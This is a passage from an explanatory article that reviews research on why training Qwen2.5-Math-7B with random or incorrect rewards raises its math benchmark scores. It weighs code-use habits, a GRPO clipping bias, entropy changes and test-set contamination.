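| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
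| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | +10.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% | −28.6 |

Both mathematics models improved substantially, as the code explanation predicts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding one sentence to the prompt, without any training, produced about 70% of the gain from 300 steps of training on random rewards. The Llama models got worse, which also makes sense because the sentence led them to use a method they never used on their own.

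Qwen2.5-7B's drop is harder to explain. The model already used code in 92.2% of its answers, so the forced opening could have added code to at most 39 more. Only 24 of those were originally correct, and losing all of them would have lowered the score by only 4.8 points, but it fell by 19.4. The forced opening must therefore have turned many correct answers that already contained code into wrong ones, perhaps because the model began programming before it had worked through the problem in words. In the distance example, the formula and the substituted numbers came before the program.

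The forced opening therefore tests more than whether an answer contains code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually sensitive to its prompt. Even meaningless filler text raised its score, so a gain from adding one sentence is only moderate evidence that the sentence's content caused it.

In the second experiment, Shao and colleagues trained the models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the string "python" and 0 for every other response. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. Both mathematics models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

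This result shows that a preference for code is easy to strengthen and that strengthening it doesn't harm the mathematics models. It's weaker evidence that code caused the gain, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under every reward in the main comparison. The better test is to stop the model from using code and see whether the gain disappears.

### Withholding rewards from code

For that test, Shao and colleagues changed three of the original rewards so that a response earned a 1 only if it met the original requirement and did not contain the string "python". Under the altered format reward, for example, a response needed a boxed answer and could not contain that string. The published training curves for these runs cover about 60 steps.

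The format reward stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B when answers containing code received no reward. This is the strongest evidence that code mattered, but the rule did more than prevent the usual increase in code use. About two thirds of the model's original answers contained code, and the rule penalized all such answers. Some of the missing improvement could be due to losing code that the model was already using well.

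The incorrect-label reward raised MATH-500 accuracy as much with the no-Python condition as without it. It also still raised accuracy on AMC and AIME, but by less than before. Ground-truth rewards continued to help too. The model can therefore improve a great deal on MATH-500 without writing more code, even when the labels are wrong.

The same change helped models whose code answers were worse. OLMo 2 7B SFT had lost accuracy under the original format and incorrect-label rewards. With the no-Python condition added, it gained 8.9 points from the format reward and 5.5 from the incorrect-label reward. Neither reward used a correct answer, so a non-Qwen model could improve without any information about correctness if the reward discouraged a habit that lowered its accuracy. OLMo's failure to benefit from spurious rewards in the main comparison may be partly due to the particular rewards chosen.

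The published tests don't include a no-Python version of the random reward. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because a reward that excludes code depends on what the model writes, unlike a purely random one. For random rewards, the evidence that code use explains the improvement therefore comes from the rise in code use during training, the questions the model switched to answering with code, and the effect of the forced opening. Code use and accuracy also rose together in a later experiment that changed GRPO's clipping rule.

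Searching for the string "python" is a crude way to detect reasoning with code. A program without that label would count as ordinary language, and an answer that merely mentioned Python would count as code. In the no-Python runs, the model could have kept its reward by writing code and leaving out the word. The search also can't distinguish a program that supplies the answer from one that repeats a finished calculation, as in the polar-coordinates example. The increase from 65% to over 90% is too large to dismiss as a labeling problem, but these percentages measure how often the word appears, which only approximates how often the model reasons with code.

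In 2025, Shao and colleagues described code reasoning as a case study, not a complete explanation. They again called it a case study in their February 2026 abstract, which describes it as a habit that training can amplify. The experiments support this view. Using more code probably caused a large part of the gain from the format reward and some of the gain from other rewards, but the incorrect-label result shows that at least one other change contributed.

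### Repetition

One candidate is repetition. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen2.5-Math models were more likely than Llama or OLMo to keep repeating the same text, and that answers with code often didn't have this problem. They designed a reward of 0 for any response in which some string appeared more than ten times and 1 for every other response.

Both mathematics models improved on MATH-500 and AMC under this reward, while the other models improved very little or got worse. As with the Python reward, a gain in Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence by itself. But repetition would explain several of the earlier findings. A response that loops until it reaches the length limit may never give a boxed answer, even to an easy question. If many of the original answers in natural language failed this way, switching to code would especially improve accuracy on easy questions, and accuracy could also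 rise on questions the models still answered in natural language.

Repetition also complicates the comparison between answers with and without code. Part of the original gap in accuracy, 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, may have arisen because responses with code were more likely to finish, rather than because writing a program helped with the mathematics. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing only finished responses, or by forcing the model to finish without changing how it reasons, but Shao and colleagues did neither. They conclude more generally that several habits are associated with correct answers in these models, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen those habits without information about which answers are correct.

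### Why incorrect labels might help

The incorrect-label reward works surprisingly well, with or without code. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many of the wrong labels may be close to the correct answer, so matching them still takes mostly sound reasoning. The labels may also act partly as a format reward, since a response can match one only if it reaches an answer the extractor can find. They argue that this also takes some correct reasoning.

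They add in their slides that a few of the "wrong" labels may be variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor failed to recognize. Rewarding those labels would reward correct answers, so an experiment on incorrect labels can contain an unknown amount of correct supervision. To avoid this, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks model-generated labels a second time to confirm that they are wrong.

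In the no-Python tests, the format reward stopped working, but incorrect labels helped as much as before on MATH-500. This suggests that incorrect labels do more than encourage the model to finish and box an answer. Rewarding it for matching a plausible wrong answer may also give it useful information, either because the reasoning behind that answer is mostly right or because some of the labels are actually correct. The comparison isn't perfect, since the incorrect-label run trained only on questions that the model usually got wrong.

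Near misses can't be the whole explanation either, because they don't help every model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced varying shares of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics, Llama learned to produce its training labels almost equally well no matter how many were wrong, but its test accuracy declined once half or more were wrong. It had apparently learned the wrong answers themselves. Qwen kept its gains with as many as 70% of the labels wrong. Rewarding a plausible wrong answer can strengthen either the sound reasoning before it or the error at the end, and the outcome seems to depend on the model.

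## Can random rewards push a model in one direction?

A random reward, unlike a wrong label, does not depend on the response, so the GRPO formula implies that its updates should cancel out. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy and use of code both rose in the random-reward run, which looks like the result of many updates pushing in the same direction.

### Why the average update is zero

Suppose that a coin decides each reward in a group of *G* rollouts. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. The coin also treats all the rollouts alike, so every advantage has the same average over all the ways the coin could land. Equal averages that add up to zero must each be zero:

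$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}[A_i]=0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[A_1]=\dots=\mathbb{E}[A_G]\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}[A_i]=0.$$

Without clipping, a token adds ρA to the formula, and training moves the weights along A∇ρ. Here ∇ρ is the gradient, the change in the weights that raises the token's probability fastest. The coin flips are independent of the token, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

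$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho]=0.$$

Symmetry gives the same result when the rewards are fair coin flips. Swapping the 1s and 0s in any set of rewards produces an equally likely set and reverses the sign of every advantage, so each possible update has an equally likely opposite.

Shao and colleagues point out that when most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized answers are correct too. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and the coin rewards eight of the 16, an average of six correct rollouts receive an advantage of +1 and six receive −1. The pushes toward and away from correct solutions are equally strong, so the high share of correct answers among those rewarded doesn't explain why random rewards work.

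Even when the average update is zero, each run uses one particular sequence of coin flips, so every update moves the model and the moves add up to a random walk. A random walk alone should help the model with some seeds and harm it with others. Shao and colleagues saw gains across seeds with standard GRPO, so they looked for a part of the algorithm that pushes the model in one direction.

### How clipping breaks the symmetry

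Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Each step has eight updates, and token ratios can differ from 1 from the second update onward. The earlier updates used other rollouts, so a token's ratio is still essentially independent of its own reward.

The gradient is zero when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1+ε, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1−ε. Let μ be the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. Because the overall average advantage is zero, the same product for negative advantages is −μ. Averaging over the coin flips then gives three cases.

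| Token's ratio ρ | Positive advantages | Negative advantages | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1−ε | +μ∇ρ | 0 | +μ∇ρ, which raises the probability |
| Between the limits | +μ∇ρ | −μ∇ρ | 0 |
| Above 1+ε | 0 | −μ∇ρ | −μ∇ρ, which lowers the probability |

For groups of 16 and a fair coin, μ is about 0.48. Clipping therefore leaves a nonzero average push, but only on tokens whose probabilities have moved outside the limits. It pushes those probabilities back toward their values when the model wrote the rollout.

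Clipping restrains large changes in a token's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that it also creates a bias, because the limits are proportional to the token's original probability. With their clip width of 0.2, a token that starts at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore push this token back up after a large fall but can never push it down after a rise. The same is true of any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping can push it back down after a rise of less than half a percentage point. They suggest that over many updates, probability collects on the tokens that were already likely.

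The example doesn't prove that this must happen, because clipping also pushes a rare token back up if its probability falls below the lower limit of 0.016. Which effect is stronger depends on how often tokens cross each limit, and the derivation doesn't determine that. Shao and colleagues therefore measured the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its own rollouts. As they had predicted, it rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly level without it.

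In their account, the bias acts on every model but helps only those whose common habits tend to give correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has such a habit, code reasoning, while the Llama and OLMo models have no comparably useful one.

### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gain, removing it should make the gain disappear. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted the clip from the formula and kept eight updates per step. In another, they put all 1,024 rollouts into a single update, which keeps every ratio at 1. In the third, they drew only eight questions at a time, which gives 128 rollouts that also fit in a single update.

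In a comparison of up to 650 steps, code use and accuracy rose together in the run with clipping but in none of the runs without it. Shao and colleagues then repeated all four versions for 200 steps with different seeds. The clipped runs improved consistently, while the unclipped runs showed no meaningful improvement on average. However, the unclipped runs that had clipping deleted from the formula varied greatly, and several reached high accuracy.

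The two single-update versions don't isolate the effect of clipping, because they also make one eighth as many updates per step as standard training. Their first 200 steps contain as many updates as 25 standard steps, and 650 steps contain as many as about 81. The version with 1,024 rollouts per update also averages over more coin flips, which makes each update less noisy. If the gain came from noise moving the model around, fewer updates and less noise would both reduce it, even if clipping had no effect.

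Deleting the clip from the formula avoids this problem, but the runs without it gave erratic results. When runs end far apart, their average is weak evidence unless there are many of them. Even so, Shao and colleagues called the clipping bias a conjecture in 2025 but offered it as the explanation in 2026.

One of the paper's own results is hard to explain by clipping. Clipping can create a bias only through rollouts with a nonzero advantage, and those were rare in the run with a 0.001 probability of reward. Yet that run reached about the same accuracy as the run with a 0.5 probability. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, may be part of the reason. AdamW, the usual choice, scales each change according to the size of recent gradients, which can magnify small or rare gradients. Even so, a bias that depends on clipped tokens should have been much weaker in the 0.001 run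 and produced a smaller gain.

### Opposite results from a second group

Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in a paper released in December 2025 and presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same DeepScaleR questions, with fair-coin rewards and the same learning rate, group size, batch size and clip width. They reached the opposite conclusion, because accuracy on MATH-500 often improved when they disabled clipping and sometimes declined when they enabled it.

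They also recorded how often clipping had any effect. They report that it affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training generally. In these runs it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens and averaged about 0.1%, or roughly four tokens in a response of 4,096.

In further experiments, they narrowed the clip width to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. A narrower width makes clipping more frequent, so if clipping drove the improvement, narrowing it should have changed the outcome. At every width, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones all ended near 70%. This is moderately good evidence against the clipping explanation. It would be stronger if random-reward runs in the original experiments had not also reached about 70%, because runs can reach the same ceiling for different reasons.

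Their third argument is mathematical. They split the GRPO formula into a raw term, which is what the formula would be without clipping, and a correction that upper clipping adds to it:

$$N_{\text{raw}}=\sum_t \rho_t A,\qquad C^{+}=\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A.$$

Chen and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the ratio of the raw term's average absolute size to the correction's. With the settings of the Qwen runs, this limit is 17.15. They conclude that the clipping bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

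### Does 17 to 1 settle the matter?

The bound compares the sizes of the terms but not their signs. The raw term is large in any single update, but under random rewards its direction changes from update to update and it averages to zero. A small term that always points the same way can therefore have a larger total effect over many updates.

Suppose each update combines a random push 17 units long with a steady push of one unit. Random pushes partly cancel, so after *n* updates they typically add up to about 17√*n* units, while the steady pushes add up to *n*. The totals are equal after 289 updates, or about 36 steps of a standard run. After the full 2,400 updates, the random pushes add up to about 830 units and the steady ones to 2,400.

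This calculation doesn't establish the clipping explanation, because 17 is only a minimum. If the true ratio were above 49, the square root of 2,400, the random part would still be larger at the end of training. The bound also counts the correction's absolute size, and perhaps only some of that points consistently in one direction. The bound therefore allows for a clipping bias that dominates the run or one that hardly matters.

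The guaranteed ratio of 17.15 also depends heavily on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that no token ever has a probability below one in a million, although most tokens in a large vocabulary fall below that whenever the next word is fairly obvious. Halving the assumed minimum lowers the ratio to about 4.6, and dividing it by ten leaves no guarantee. They also use the learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, as the step size in a simplified model where each update acts directly on token probabilities. In that model, one update would change a probability of one half by less than one part in a million. In real training, the learning rate applies to billions of weights at once, and their combined effect on a token's probability can be far larger.

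The runs are better evidence than the bound. If accuracy often rises without clipping, clipping can't be necessary for the gain. But Chen and colleagues also have to explain the gain, because an unbiased random walk should lower accuracy about as often as it raises it.

A random walk with no average push in any direction can still spend most of its time in one region if its steps are smaller there, because leaving takes longer. Chen and colleagues observe that accuracy fluctuates widely in models that start near 50% and much less in models near 70%. If the same holds within a single run, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B could change at random until it was high and then tend to stay there. The runs with different reward probabilities would fit this account, since they stayed at high accuracy once they reached it. This is still a hypothesis, and it does not explain why the steps would get smaller.

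### Entropy as a rival explanation

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For the next token, it is

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

where π(*a*) is the probability of token *a*. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the entropy is about 0.42. At 0.95 and 0.05 it falls to about 0.20. A low-entropy model gives much the same response every time.

According to Chen and colleagues, Agarwal and others trained models only to lower their entropy, making them more confident, and found substantial gains in reasoning without checking any answers. If random rewards also lower entropy, they might help for the same reason.

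Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain how clipping could push a model in one direction in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that under random rewards, the unclipped part of the formula has no first-order effect on entropy, meaning no effect proportional to the step size. Any first-order effect comes from the clipping terms, where the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

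The reason is that language models give nearly all the probability to one token at most positions. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Only the unlikely alternatives can exceed the upper limit at such positions, and stopping their rise keeps the distribution narrow. The lower limit keeps the distribution wider by stopping unlikely alternatives from falling further. When Park and colleagues started from an untrained network, which spreads probability almost evenly, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

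With both limits at the usual 0.2, the upper limit has the stronger effect, and entropy fell in their random-reward runs. The upper limit may have more effect partly because a network's outputs are closer to logarithms of probabilities than to probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability has to rise by only 0.18 to reach the upper limit, but has to fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one.

Park and colleagues also tested single updates in a real network. They trained a Qwen2.5-3B model for one update, then made four copies of the model and its optimizer state. Each copy made a second update on the same data, with no clipping, only the lower clipping limit, only the upper limit, or both. They measured each copy's entropy on the same text. Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and adding the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. With both limits, entropy was about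 0.0009 lower than with neither.

The net effect is tiny, but if it stayed the same for 300 updates, it would add up to 0.28, more than the drop in the two-token example above. Other models and settings will give different numbers, and the effect probably shrinks as entropy falls. Still, the experiment shows that clipping can matter even when it affects very few tokens, because it pushes entropy consistently in one direction.

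Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell steadily in clipped runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rose in unclipped ones. They explain the rise by an effect proportional to the square of the step size, which can raise or lower entropy depending on how uneven the starting probabilities are. In a model with only two possible responses, unclipped random rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely response has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is higher. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions and estimated that entropy should rise on 358 of the questions.

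Most of the evidence suggests that lower entropy does not improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both in runs where entropy fell and in runs where it rose. They also trained the model on past AIME problems, which are harder than those in DeepScaleR. With clipping, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, and in one run accuracy declined as well. Without clipping, entropy rose, and accuracy increased in some runs and decreased in others.

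The clearest gain without clipping came from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. With clipping disabled, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards. Around step 150, its gradients became enormous and its accuracy collapsed. Clipping is meant to prevent this kind of failure, and Chen and colleagues regard that as its main function.

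Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and they suggest that this may be the main effect of training on spurious rewards. But the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues trained did not improve in the same way, so lower entropy can't be enough to produce a gain. Concentrating probability helps only if the responses that become more common are better than the ones they replace. With that condition added, the entropy explanation is close to Shao and colleagues' own. Entropy measures the overall change, and writing code is one habit that becomes more common. Neither explanation easily accounts for the unclipped runs that improved while entropy rose.

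Park and colleagues' results with real rewards also suggest that entropy and average accuracy are only loosely connected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with the usual limits and three times with the upper limit removed. On average across four tests, removing it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32) from 53.5% to 58.5%, while accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Pass@32 rose because higher entropy made the model's attempts more varied.

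### Why the two groups' runs differ

The two groups' results for unclipped training are closer than their conclusions. Shao and colleagues found that runs with the clip removed sometimes reached high accuracy, and Chen and colleagues found that such runs often reached it. With so few runs, chance could account for much of the difference. If each unclipped run had a 50% chance of success, a group that ran six seeds would see five or more successes about 11% of the time and two or fewer about 34% of the time.

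The disagreement about clipped training is harder to explain. Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains, while Chen and colleagues saw some runs decline. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt, saying that theirs asks for a boxed answer and the one in the original experiments did not. But the official Qwen prompt that Shao and colleagues used also asks for one, so the box instruction is unlikely to be the cause. The prompts may still have differed in some other way, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is sensitive enough to its prompt that this could affect its starting score.

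Software is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues trained with the verl package, while Shao and colleagues followed the default evaluation setup of a different package, OpenRLHF. Small differences in code can change how clipping works even when the settings match. For example, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that common training software rounds the logarithms of token probabilities to a 16-bit format before it calculates the ratio. Rounding errors go up and down equally often, but converting back from logarithms makes the upward errors larger than the downward ones. An error of +0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.105 and an error of −0.1 multiplies it by 0.905, so the average multiplier is slightly above 1.

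As a result, tokens reach the upper limit more often than they should and the lower limit less often. Petrenko and colleagues show that this has the same effect as setting a tighter upper limit and lowers entropy. Two runs that both set the clip width to 0.2 could therefore differ in how strongly clipping favors likely tokens. To find out whether this explains the conflicting results, researchers would have to run both groups' code with the same precision.

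Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower performance, but their settings differed much more. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell's group limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens, trained on MATH questions, and used half the batch size and one fifth the learning rate of the other two studies. A lower learning rate moves the ratios less between updates, so fewer of them are clipped. The Oertell results are therefore weak evidence for or against either group.

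### An experiment that could decide

Park and colleagues made a four-way comparison for a single update. Repeating it over a full training run with random rewards would be more informative. Researchers would train the same model with no clipping, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both limits, using the same codebase, the same prompt and eight updates per step in every run. Because the unclipped runs vary so much, each version would need perhaps 20 seeds or more.

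If clipping raises accuracy by lowering entropy, the version with only the upper limit should improve most reliably, followed by the version with both limits. The version with only the lower limit should do worst. If the gain comes from a random walk that tends to settle in high-accuracy states, all four versions should improve about equally often, though perhaps at different speeds.

A test that needs less compute could measure the bias directly. Partway through a training step, researchers would save the model and calculate the next update twice, once with a set of coin flips and once with every flip reversed. Without clipping, the two gradients cancel exactly, so anything left in their average comes from clipping. New coin flips require no new rollouts, so researchers could repeat this hundreds of times with little compute and precisely estimate the direction in which clipping pushes the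 model. They could then train a copy of the model on that average alone. If code use and accuracy rose as they did in the original run, clipping would be enough to explain the gain; otherwise, the gain would have to come from the noise that the averaging removed.

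## Leaked test questions and fresh problems

The clipping and entropy explanations both require the model's likely responses to be good. Shao and colleagues attribute the quality of these responses to Qwen's tendency to write code. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues offered another reason. They proposed that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test questions and their solutions, and that training on spurious rewards made the model more likely to reproduce them. The AAAI conference published their paper in March 2026.

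Wu and colleagues compared this explanation with another, that Qwen is so strong at mathematics that even noisy training helps it. If Qwen's strength were the cause, spurious rewards should also improve its performance on problems that no model has seen. They therefore needed new problems and a way to measure how much of each test Qwen had memorized.

### Finishing a question from its opening words

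Outside researchers can't search Qwen's training data, so Wu and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in the model's output. They gave the model only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each test question, as plain text without a chat template. The model continued the text, always choosing the most probable token.

They scored the continuations in two ways. Completion rate is the share of questions for which the model reproduces the missing text exactly. Answer accuracy is the share for which the continuation contains the right final answer, even though the model received only part of the question.

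One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Given only the first 40% of the question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest word for word, worked through a solution and gave 7 as its boxed answer. Llama 3.1 8B completed the text as a different question about divisors, added five multiple-choice options and picked 16.

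Llama's continuation is reasonable, since many questions could begin with those words. Nothing in the fragment points to 2²⁴, so Qwen could not have arrived at it through mathematical skill alone.

The table gives the results for a cut at 60%, along with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on whole questions under the same conditions.

| Test set | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest reproduced exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answer from 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answer from whole question | Llama 3.1 8B: rest reproduced exactly |
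|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14.7% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 273 MATH-500 questions exactly. Even from the first 40%, it completed 39.2% of them and answered 41.2% correctly.

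The Llama 3.1 8B base model answered only 2.4% of the MATH-500 fragments cut at 60%, but it also answered only 1.6% of the whole questions in this setup, so its score on fragments would be low with or without memorization. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the whole questions and 15.0% of the fragments, which shows that a model can get some fragments right without having memorized them. The fragment may already contain everything needed to solve the problem, or the answer may be a small number that is easy to guess. Still, the instruction-tuned Llama kept only about a third of its accuracy when it lost 40% of the text, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

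On the AIME 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four of 30 right whether it saw the whole text or only the first 40%. On the 2025 problems, it got five right from the whole text and none from the first 60% or 40%, as one would expect of a model that has to work the answer out. These scores come from single attempts on small sets, but averages over 16 sampled attempts show the same contrast. When the model received only 40% of the text, its accuracy fell from 18.3% to 14.2% on the 2024 problems and from 6.9% to zero on the 2025 problems.

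LiveMathBench is a set of difficult problems that its developers update. Wu and colleagues used the May 2025 version, which came out months after the Qwen2.5 models. Neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any of the questions when given 60% of the text. The fall in answer accuracy adds little evidence here, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only seven of the 100 problems when given the full text.

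### False alarms and misses

A model can also finish a question correctly because the ending is easy to predict. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested how often this happens by running the completion test on seven models with AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but the models still reproduced the ending exactly in 6.2% of cases when shown the first 80% of the text. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is missing at that point. This probably explains why, in the original audit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems when shown the same share of the text, and Llama completed three.

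Anand found no exact matches on either year's problems when the prompt contained 40% or 60% of the text. MATH-500 questions are often short, and 36% of them have eight words or fewer left after the first 60%, so models can probably guess some of the endings. But given 60% of the text, five of the seven models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, completed only 1.2% to 3.0% of MATH-500. Llama's rate was similar, at 3.8%. Correct guesses might therefore account for three or four percentage points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6%, which leaves around 250 questions that the model had very likely memorized.

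The test can also miss memorized material, so a low completion rate is poor evidence that a model's training data excluded the benchmark questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same model after further training on reasoning written by a larger model, completed 2.6%. The further training may have weakened the model's memory of the questions, or it may have made the model less likely to respond to a fragment by continuing it.

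### Audits of Qwen3

The same problem affects the results for Qwen3, the next generation. Wu and colleagues tested both the base models and the post-trained versions that most people use. The table shows how many MATH-500 questions each model completed when given 60% of the text.

| Size | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6% | 7.4% |

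Larger base models completed more of the truncated questions, but post-training hid most of this ability. Someone who audited only the post-trained models could have concluded that Qwen3 was nearly free of leaked questions. None of the six models completed any AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench question truncated at that point.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* repeated the partial-question test on Qwen3-8B before and after training with incorrect rewards. Given fragments of MATH-500 questions, the model again produced the missing text and the answers, but training increased this recall less than it did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen3-8B's accuracy still rose substantially. If the gains came only from recall, a smaller increase in recall should have produced a clearly smaller gain in accuracy.

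Another kind of audit gives different results about which models are contaminated. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a method called CoDeC, which puts other questions from a test set before a question and checks whether the model then assigns that question a lower probability. Examples in the same style normally help a model predict a text, so a drop suggests that the model had memorized it. CoDeC flagged 45.9% of MATH questions for Qwen3-4B and 51.2% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which gained little or nothing from spurious rewards. It also flagged 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data are older than MATH, so a good part of any model's score may be false alarms.

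CoDeC seems to detect general familiarity with a test set, while the completion test detects word-for-word recall. If both are roughly right, Llama may also have seen MATH questions in pretraining without becoming able to recite them. The contamination explanation then has to rest on how much a model can recall, not on whether the questions were in its data.

### Arithmetic that nobody has published

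For problems that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, and called the result RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made out of them. To build an expression with a given number of steps, it joins two shorter ones with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The full collection has 1,000 expressions for each length from one step to 20. This is one of the five-step problems:

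$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

Its value is 8586.00036544592. Models almost never produce so many digits correctly, so the usual reward of 1 or 0 would nearly always be 0 and would give GRPO nothing to compare. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a reward that depends on how close the answer *a* is to the true value *b*:

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right).$$

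Half of the reward depends on the size of the error and half on the error as a fraction of the true value. The small constant ϵ prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of more than 0.999. An answer of 8500 is off by more than 1, so it gets nothing from the first half, but it gets nearly all of the second, for a total of about 0.495. An answer of zero gets almost nothing.

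Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 for training and 300 held back for testing. With the correct reward, the score rose steadily and passed Max@16, the best reward among 16 attempts by the model before training. The paper uses Max@16 instead of pass@16 because hardly any answer earns a full reward of 1. A trained model that beats Max@16 is doing more than picking the best of the answers it could already give. They suggest that Qwen had learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations.

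Random and incorrect-label rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains to learning the answer format. The inverted reward, which is higher the further an answer is from the truth, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also improved with correct rewards but did not exceed its Max@16. With spurious rewards, it fell below its starting level.

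Wu and colleagues concluded from these runs that strength in mathematics can't explain the MATH-500 gains and that contamination must. The first conclusion is reasonable, because Qwen was clearly the stronger of the two models at this arithmetic and random rewards still didn't help it much. The second doesn't follow, because the gains could also have some cause other than mathematical strength or contamination.

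Writing a program for a MATH-500 question makes the model turn a description into definite quantities and operations, which may help even if the program never runs. A RandomCalculation problem is already a formula, so a program would only copy it out. The model would then have to produce the value of the whole expression in one step, which is harder than working through it step by step. If random rewards strengthen common habits, and writing code is the habit that helps on MATH-500, these rewards should do little for long arithmetic. The habit and contamination explanations therefore both predict the result that Wu and colleagues found.

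The fresh-problem experiment also changed the training data and the reward. In the MATH-500 experiments, the model trained on thousands of varied competition problems and then took a different test. Here it trained on 700 problems of a single type and took a test of the same type. The correct reward used a graded scale, so it gave more information about each answer than the correct reward in the MATH-500 runs. All these changes would favor the correct reward over the random one, even without contamination.

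### New competition problems

A closer test would keep the original training and replace only the test questions, using new problems of the same style and difficulty as MATH-500. The AIME 2025 results partly meet this standard. Spurious rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on these problems than on the 2024 ones. The audit provides a concrete reason for the difference, because the model could complete six of the 2024 problems from 60% of their text but none of the 2025 problems. This is the best match between memory and gains in the evidence so far. But the AIME gains come from only a few problems, and even the 2025 problems may not be entirely new. Anand notes that the MathArena project found similar versions of several of them that were online before the contest.

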